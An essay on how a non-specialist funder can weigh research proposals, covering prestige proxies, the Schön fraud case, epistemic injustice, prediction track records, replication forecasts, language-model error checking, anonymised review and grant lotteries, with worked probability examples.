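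A reader of the forum post *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field* asked whether the title meant that people were softening their opinions to please outsiders, or choosing research that would impress their peers. The post's author thought both were bad but had meant that companies and programmes recruit people who look good over people likely to solve alignment.

The author later partly retracted this, thinking it happened less than the post claimed. Organisations do hire people without impressive credentials, but they don't boast about these hires, even the ones who do well. If so, the problem is instead that people outside the field see only the hires with famous names on their CVs, overestimate how much those names matter and spend more effort collecting them. An organisation could correct that impression by publishing how its recruits had shown their ability.

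Preparing for a selection process can be useful. Someone who practises for a coding test may become a better programmer, and a programme that asks applicants for a small piece of original research gets some research from them. Gaming does the most damage when applicants can appear capable with much less effort than it takes to become capable. An applicant can learn to write a convincing personal statement in a weekend, but has no similar shortcut to a correct proof of a hard theorem.

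### Fraud under a good name

In early 2002, Jan Hendrik Schön was one of the most admired young physicists in the world. He worked at Bell Labs in New Jersey and reported making superconductors, lasers and molecule-sized transistors out of organic materials. A novice who checked his credentials would have found almost nothing to worry about.

| Proxy | What a novice would have found | What the people behind it had seen |
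|---|---|---|
| Employer | Bell Labs, home of several Nobel Prize-winning discoveries | His results, but not his original data |
| Senior co-author | Bertram Batlogg, a leading expert on superconductors | Graphs, but not the crucial measurements |
| Journals | At least 15 papers in *Science* and *Nature* | Manuscripts |
| Prizes | Three in two years | His published record |
| Output | In 2001, a paper every eight days on average | Nothing further |

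All five of these apparently good signs trace back to graphs that Schön had produced himself, and nobody listed in the last column had watched him get an important result. The journals' reviewers could see where he worked, and the prize juries could see where he had published.

Other laboratories tried to repeat Jan Hendrik Schön's experiments and failed. Many of these researchers blamed themselves, because the samples were hard to make and Bell Labs, where he worked, was known for its skill. The lab's reputation therefore led them to discount evidence against his results. Then two outside physicists, Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen, noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments had identical noise. Random noise doesn't repeat, so at least one of the graphs had to be wrong.

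Bell Labs asked a committee led by the physicist Malcolm Beasley to investigate. In September 2002 the committee reported that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. He had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his original data. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct, and Bell Labs fired Schön.

Reading the papers didn't help either, since expert reviewers had done that. A funder who relied on a specialist's reading instead of proxies would probably have trusted Schön too. His fame also helped to catch him, because so many people tried to build on his results. A fabricated paper on an obscure topic might never be checked again. And fraud is too rare for a funder to investigate every applicant for it.

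Judging by proxies can favor fabricators. An honest physicist has to report what the experiment shows, which is often dull or ambiguous, while Schön, who fabricated data, could report the results his colleagues were hoping for. If journals and prize juries reward clear, exciting results, a fabricator is more likely to win their approval than an honest researcher of the same ability, so their approval is some evidence against honesty.

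### Injustice to people passed over

The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a different kind of harm in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A person suffers testimonial injustice when a listener believes them less than they deserve because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Prejudice keeps the white jurors from believing his truthful account. The listener misses a truth, but Fricker thinks the listener also wrongs the speaker by not treating him as someone who can know things and pass them on.

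An able researcher without credentials can be passed over without suffering this injustice, because Fricker regards honest, reasonable mistakes as bad luck. The funder makes such a mistake if she correctly believes that 12% of proposals without a letter are sound and therefore passes over one that happens to be excellent. But she does the applicant an injustice if she assumes without evidence that graduates of universities in poor countries are careless, even if she believes she is judging only the credential.

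The two cases are hard to separate because access to credentials often depends on money, nationality or personal connections. An unprejudiced funder may therefore rely on a credential that reflects someone else's prejudice. Testimonial injustice can also lead to outcomes that seem to justify it. People who expect disbelief may stop applying, like the Dutch researchers who narrowly missed a grant, and their thin CVs then seem to confirm the low opinion of them.

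Nobody has a right to a grant, and a funder with money for one project must turn down the other proposals, but she can do so without disbelieving them. She can tell the second applicant that she couldn't find anyone to assess the theorem, instead of telling the applicant or other funders that the work is weak. She loses nothing by saying this, and it prevents the next funder from using her refusal as a proxy for the quality of the work.

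### When a filter pays

Reading everything would avoid many of these problems, but people have limited time. During Simcoe and Waguespack's study, the internet engineers received about 80 new or revised proposals a week, averaging 23 pages each. At three minutes a page, one person would need 92 hours a week to read them. Lusher (2023) reports that when many economics working papers come out together, each gets less attention and does worse later, even if its authors are prominent.

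The funder's own case is easier, and she can work out whether to read beyond the endorsed proposals. In the original example, 10 of the 18 proposals with a letter were sound, and so were 10 of the 82 without one. Suppose she can hire a specialist who approves 80% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones, with errors unrelated to the letter-writers'. The average value of having one more proposal read, and funding it if the specialist approves, is:

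value = s × 0.8 × b − (1 − s) × 0.1 × g − c

Here s is the chance that the proposal is sound, b is the net benefit of funding a sound project, g is the grant money lost on an unsound one, and c is the cost of the reading. Let b be $100,000, g $50,000 and c $1,000.

For a proposal without a letter, s is 12% and the value is about $4,400, so she should have it read. An endorsed proposal is worth about $33,300 if she funds it unread and $41,200 if the specialist checks it first. So she should pay for all 100 readings if she has enough money to fund every proposal the specialist approves. Using the letters as a filter would save $82,000 in fees but lose eight sound projects.

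The answer changes if fewer than about 12% of all proposals are sound. The specialist's mistakes and fees would then cost more than the few sound projects among the unendorsed proposals are worth, so the funder would do better to read only the proposals with letters. A famous scientist who receives dozens of unsolicited theories a year, nearly all of them wrong, is in the same situation.

A limited budget also favours the filter. Suppose she can make only ten grants. The specialist will approve about nine of the 18 endorsed proposals, eight of them sound, which leaves one grant. She can fill it by sending the other proposals to the specialist in random order and stopping at the first approval, which takes five or six readings on average and costs about $5,400. Having them all read would cost $82,000, but the best use of the last grant is worth only about $29,000 on average if she picks at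 random from the proposals the specialist approves.

Reading some proposals at random works best if the funder sets aside money for them before she sees any letters of endorsement. Researchers without endorsements then have a real chance of being funded. Over several rounds, she will also learn how many sound proposals come without a letter, which she couldn't learn by reading only the endorsed ones.

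## What a non-specialist can check directly

The funder can't always find or afford a specialist. Some checks need no training in the field, though they vary widely in how long they take and how well they have worked in tests.

### Keeping score of predictions

A non-specialist can check some expert claims by watching what happens. In Goldman's example, someone who couldn't have predicted an eclipse can still see whether it occurs when the expert said it would. Similarly, someone who can't tell what is wrong with an air conditioner can see whether the recommended treatment gets it running. Goldman adds that it should recover faster than untreated systems do. Without that comparison, a doctor could seem successful by treating colds, which clear up on their own.

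To score a forecaster, the funder needs each prediction in writing, with a date, a probability and what would count as wrong. She can then square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average of these squares over many predictions is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Scoring an expert's predictions is easy, but a useful record takes a long time to build, and few people in AI safety have made even ten predictions that anyone could check. Suppose one expert answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another answers 60% correctly. After ten questions, the worse expert has the better record 24% of the time, and they tie 17% of the time. After 100 questions, the worse expert is ahead only 6% of the time.

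Huang, in *Track Records*, argues that records can mislead even when everyone can see them and nobody disputes them. She simulated a group of scientists who are trying to estimate how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They then mix the result with the average opinion of the colleagues who have predicted the tosses best so far:

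new belief = c × belief from own evidence + (1 − c) × average belief of chosen colleagues

Each scientist has a different c, between 0 and 1, and consults between the top 5% and the top half of the group. Huang measured a scientist's prestige by how much others sought their opinion, and checked whether prestigious scientists had the most accurate beliefs.

Prestige soon became a good guide to accuracy when the scientists kept records but ignored one another's opinions. It became a much poorer guide, and the whole group became less accurate, once they listened to the colleagues with the best records. Some scientists had good records because they were lucky with the early tosses, and their errors spread. Everyone's beliefs then became so similar that it was hard to tell the better scientists from the worse by later tosses. Accuracy improved greatly if everyone waited for 50 tosses before listening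 to anyone, and modestly if half of them chose their sources at random.

This is a simulation with one coin, and Huang describes a similar model by Bruner and Holman in which the most reliable scientists end up guiding the rest. People in that model learn slowly whom to trust, so early luck has less effect over time. The problem also comes from scientists adopting one another's beliefs, so an outsider who only records whose predictions came true doesn't add to it. But she should give more weight to predictions made before most of the field agreed with them.

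The funder can build a short track record for an applicant by paying in stages. Her first applicant could predict that by June the detection tool will catch at least 80% of the concealment that another team trains into a model. If it catches only 30%, she can reconsider the second payment without understanding how the tool works.

### Watching who answers objections

A novice who can't judge an argument itself can still observe how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection, she may infer that this expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman called this indirect argumentative justification.

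Someone can debate better without being the better expert, and even the better expert may be wrong on this question. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide when people pay a lot for it, as they do when hiring expert witnesses.

For a 1973 study, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture educators and mental health professionals on game theory in medical education, and coached him to fill the talk with contradictions and meaningless phrases. Most of the audience rated him favourably. The experiment shows that a polished lecture can get favourable ratings without any content. It doesn't show that listeners can't tell such a lecture from a real expert's, because no expert gave a comparable one.

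Audiences judge better when they can hear the other side and check some of what it says. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the human judges hadn't read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the models more persuasive helped the judges, presumably because the text gave more support to the true answer. However, the judges could see which quotations really came from the text, and the funder has no similar help with a disputed step in a proof.

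She can get some of the benefit by sending each applicant the same two or three written objections and allowing a week for replies. Applicants who think quickly then have no advantage, and she can see whether each reply deals with the objection or changes the subject. She would still miss an invented answer, so she should send the replies back to whoever raised the objections. This takes her an hour or two, plus some of the critic's time.

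### Guessing which findings will replicate

A novice can also ask whether a finding sounds plausible. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short descriptions of 27 prominent findings and asked them to guess whether each had replicated. Those given only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those also told how strong the original evidence was.

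The guesses were most informative when people agreed. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, the researchers' own summary of an earlier draft, reports successful replications for nine of the ten findings people believed most, five of the 13 in between, and none of the four they doubted most. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou said in an interview with Social Science Space, *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), that participants had expected about 75% of findings to replicate. They suggested treating public disbelief as a red flag that should make researchers collect more evidence.

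The researchers had helped the participants by rewriting the studies in plain language. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) tested people without such summaries and found that their answers had limited power to predict replication, so some of the expertise came from the researchers' summaries.

Researchers do somewhat better when they pool their opinions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out only if a finding replicates, so the price serves as the group's estimate of the chance that it will. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects covering 103 findings. Market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of them, and the average answers to a survey of the same people did so for 66%, a difference that could be due to chance.

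The markets were much better at predicting failure than success. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, 28 did, but of the 72 they expected to replicate, only 47 did. A forecast of failure therefore cut the odds of replication to about a ninth, while a forecast of success only doubled them. Traders were too optimistic overall, expecting 63% of the findings to replicate when 49% did, so they must have seen something badly wrong with a finding before they bet against it. Gordon and colleagues add that some replications may have been too small to detect a real effect.

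Newer projects have had similar or slightly weaker results:

| Forecasters | Findings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople with a short description | 27 | 59% |
| Laypeople also told the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% |
| Researchers in a survey | 103 | 66% |
| Researchers in a market | 103 | 73% |
| Market in the SCORE programme | 37 | 73% |
| Discussion groups in the SCORE programme | 37 | 68% |
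| Beginners discussing COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 69% |
| Experienced groups discussing the same preprints | 29 | 61% |

The two SCORE figures come from *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. The Center for Open Science quotes 76% and 78% in its announcement, but those are the best results from several scoring methods. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), market prices for 28 classic psychology findings correlated at 0.43 with the outcomes. Survey answers correlated at 0.26, which could be chance. The organisers gave each trader $50 to bet with, which came to about $200 per finding, and somebody still had to run the replications to settle the bets.

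Credentials don't seem to help forecasters much. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024), the source of the table's last two rows, found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and experienced participants. It also describes a survey in which forecasters who had written an average of 90 papers each predicted whether five cancer experiments on mice would replicate. They were right in only 30% of cases. None of the five replicated, so this may show optimism rather than an inability to tell good experiments from bad.

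A quicker check is to look at the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the reported one if there were no real effect. Journals have usually wanted it below 0.05. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) found that trusting results with a p-value below 0.005 predicted replication nearly as well as the markets did, though this rule still failed often. Even when a finding replicates, the effect is likely to be smaller than the original paper reported. In SCORE, the effects in the new studies averaged less than half the size of the originals.

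Automated forecasts have a mixed record. SCORE's three systems weren't reliable, but a public competition has since produced better ones, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*. No team beat a Brier score of 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. Eight of 15 did in the third, which used health research instead of the SCORE findings. In that round, 61% of the claims the models rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. These figures use each team's best model, which nobody could have picked in advance.

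Nearly all of this evidence is about human behaviour, which everyone has some experience of. The funder's sense of what is plausible may help her judge a claim about how people respond to a chatbot, but she has little reason to trust it on the second applicant's theorem.

### Why good writing tells you less than it did

Clear, technically assured prose used to take effort and knowledge to write, so it was some evidence, though weak, of careful work. In December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* that language models had changed this. They analysed about two million preprints from three large repositories and estimated from wording patterns which authors had begun writing with a model. Those authors then posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on the other two sites.

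Among papers that showed no sign of language model use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published later in a journal or at a conference, but among papers that did, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. Reviewers apparently noticed that a model can make thin work sound sophisticated.

The comparison is observational, and authors with weaker results may have been more inclined to use a model to elaborate on them. The method for detecting model use also makes mistakes, and publication is a poor measure of soundness. The papers predate mid-2024, and models have become better at writing since then. Still, the funder should give almost no weight to correct grammar, technical vocabulary, neat organisation or a confident survey of earlier work.

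This is partly good news, because a funder who marked down clumsy English was often penalising people for where they grew up. Kusumegi and colleagues found some of the largest gains in output among researchers who were probably not native English speakers.

A non-specialist can look for things that a language model can't supply by rewriting the text, such as the original data and computer code. Checking whether a paper links to them takes a minute. In the SCORE project, analysts who had both could reproduce the published numbers precisely for 77% of papers, compared with 11% when they had to rebuild the data from public sources. Sharing makes reproduction easier, so the gap doesn't prove that the authors who shared were more careful, but sharing does let other people find their mistakes.

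### Asking a language model to find errors

A language model can read a paper in minutes and list its apparent mistakes. The funder needs to know how many real errors the model misses and how many of the mistakes it lists are false alarms.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Guijin Son and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models find errors in research papers, using 83 papers with 91 known errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the problems it reported were among these known errors, or about 15 false alarms for each real error. That overstates the false alarms, because a genuine mistake nobody had noticed before would count as one. The models also rarely found the same errors when the researchers ran them again.

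A later test had much better results on an easier task. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas or figures that disagree with the text. Experts examined 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor. Since the experts checked only what the model had flagged, the 83% doesn't show how many mistakes it missed.

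Both tests used models from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. A more lasting problem is that an error may not undermine a paper's conclusion. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper from NeurIPS 2025. If nearly every paper contains several, including sound ones, the fact that a model found some is hardly evidence against a paper. The funder needs to know whether the conclusion still holds after the mistakes are corrected.

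Neither test asked novices to separate real errors from false alarms. A novice could probably do so for some kinds of error. If the model flags a table's percentages as adding up to 112, the funder can add them up herself. But if it flags a proof for assuming that a function is continuous where it isn't, she can't tell whether the complaint is right, and a false complaint may sound just as convincing as a true one. Asking the same model again is a weak check, because it may repeat its mistake.

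If an AI model flags a particular line of a proof, a non-specialist reviewer can ask the applicant to reply, or pay a mathematician for half an hour to check that line instead of several days to check the whole proof. She should remove the names of people and institutions before giving the model a proposal, since models may rate work from famous institutions more highly. If the model finds no errors, she has learned little unless she has tested it on similar work with known errors and seen how many it catches.

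### Taking the name away

In *The status-reversal heuristic*, a post on his blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests discounting prestige by reading a Harvard professor's paper as if it came from a state university, and an economist's claim as if a sociologist had made it. This follows his earlier suggestion for cases where a small, noisy study comes first and a large replication then finds nothing. People tend to defend the first result, so he asks them to imagine that the large study came first.

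Gelman considers the objection that status is information and a good reasoner shouldn't ignore it. He replies that status sometimes adds nothing, that high-status journals can abuse it, and that people probably give it too much weight even where it tracks expertise. The last point is his main one, though he admits it is a guess and wonders whether prediction markets could test it. One reader thought that reliability rises with prestige but falls at the very top, where self-promotion is most rewarded, while another had found that it keeps rising.

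Imagining a paper without its famous name suits readers who can judge the contents. A statistician can still examine the methods, but the funder would have almost nothing left to judge the theorem by. The exercise may be more useful to her as a test of her own reactions. If she found the first applicant's budget reasonable, she can ask herself whether she would have thought so if it had come from a college she had never heard of.

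Hiding candidates' names works better than imagining different ones. A non-specialist who is hiring a researcher could pay a few finalists to do the same small task, such as finding the flaw in a short experiment, and have a specialist mark the answers without seeing the names. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on hiring and found that work samples had a correlation of 0.33 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which everyone answers the same questions. Most of those jobs weren't in research. A task that takes two days may also put off the busiest applicants.

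### Paying for an independent reading

A funder who hires a reader can choose both the reader and the questions. Asking whether the central theorem is new and whether the proof sketch has a gap gets her the judgments she can't make herself, whereas asking whether the proposal is good invites a general impression. She should also ask whether the reader knows the applicant and what would change the reader's mind.

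One reader's judgment is useful but far from certain. Cortes and Lawrence's figures for NeurIPS imply that a single reviewer's score has a correlation of about 0.68 with the quality that reviewers agree on. The correlation rises to 0.79 for the average of two scores and 0.85 for the average of three. If the first reader is unsure, a second is therefore often worth paying for, and a third less so.

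Paying peer reviewers doesn't seem to improve their reviews. The journal *Critical Care Medicine* tried offering some reviewers $250. Of those offered money, 53% agreed to review, compared with 48% of the rest, and they finished about a day sooner, but their reviews were no better.

A non-specialist can sometimes read expert evaluations that another organisation has already paid for. The Unjournal, a nonprofit, pays specialists a few hundred dollars each to evaluate research, mainly in economics and social science, and publishes their reports with any author reply. Evaluators rate papers on several scales and say how uncertain each rating is. They also predict what level of journal will eventually publish the paper, so outsiders can start to check how accurate the evaluators are. A published report is much more useful to a novice than a journal's acceptance, because it includes the evaluator's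 reasons and doubts. But few papers have one, and a funder is unlikely to find any on research proposals.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

Reviewers are better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking good ones, and some funders no longer ask them to rank the good ones. The panel sets a threshold, and a lottery decides which proposals above it get funded. If the panel's ranking of those proposals was mostly noise, the lottery loses very little accuracy, and it keeps applicants' fame from deciding close cases.

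The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, with the applicants' names hidden from the panel. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants, and 39% replied. Of those who replied, 63% found a lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% didn't, but only 40% supported one for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, so it doesn't seem to save them much work. The British Academy began using a lottery for its small grants in 2022, and has reported more applications and a more ethnically diverse group of winners. Other things changed over the same years, so the lottery may not have caused all of this.

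Neither trial shows whether lotteries lead to better research. But a lottery makes a grant less misleading as a proxy. If everyone knows that a draw decided the grant, the next funder can see that the winner only passed the same threshold as the losers in the draw.

### Ten hours and twenty proposals

Suppose the funder has twenty proposals, ten hours, and enough money for one grant and one outside review. As in the earlier examples, one proposal in five is sound, and a letter of support has a likelihood ratio of 5. Four proposals come with a letter.

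She asks a colleague to remove the names and letters and keep a list of which proposals had a letter. She spends the first hour reading the anonymous summaries, three minutes each, to check that all twenty are within her field. The colleague then gives her the four endorsed proposals and six others drawn at random, without saying which are which. She reads each of these ten for 40 minutes. She checks whether the budget fits the plan, whether the applicant says what result would count as failure, and whether the proposal answers the most obvious objection. She doesn't try to judge the technical claims.

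Suppose that this careful reading leads her to like 60% of sound proposals and 30% of unsound ones. A typical result would be that she likes two of the endorsed proposals and two of the others. The colleague now tells her which had letters:

| Proposal | Chance that it is sound |
|---|---|
| Endorsed, and she liked it | 71% |
| Endorsed, and she didn't | 42% |
| Not endorsed, and she liked it | 22% |
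| Not endorsed, and she didn't | 7% |
| Not endorsed, and she didn't read it | 12% |

She has two hours and twenty minutes left, in which to write questions for the outside reader, study the report and decide. She sends the reader one of the two endorsed proposals that she liked. If the reader approves of it, she funds it, and otherwise she funds the other one. With a reader who approves 80% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones, the checks add up like this:

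| What she uses | Chance that the grant goes to a sound proposal |
|---|---|
| A random choice | 20% |
| Letters | 56% |
| Letters and her own reading | 71% |
| Letters and the outside review | 73% |
| All three | 86% |

After she has done her own reading, the review raises the chance that the project she picks is sound by about 14 percentage points. If a sound project is worth $100,000 to her and an unsound one loses $50,000, that increase is worth about $21,000, and the review costs perhaps $1,000. Her own reading adds about as much and takes most of the ten hours she has for the week.

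These figures assume that the errors in the three checks are unrelated and that the letters are as good as she thinks. If the letters were worthless, each proposal she liked would have a 33% chance of being sound, with or without a letter, and the review would raise the chance of a sound grant to 49%. Picking at random among the four proposals she liked would then work as well as choosing by letter. If the letters are good, picking at random would lower her chance of a sound grant from 71% to 47%.

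She spent four hours reading the six proposals without letters, and none of them could have won. Even if she liked one and the outside reader approved it, its chance of being sound would rise only to 69%, just below the 71% for the endorsed ones. Reading them makes sense if she has reserved a second grant for people without endorsements. Her reading would then raise the chance that this grant goes to a sound proposal from 12% to 22%. The outside review would add another 12 points, nearly as many as it adds for the main grant, and bring the chance to 34%.
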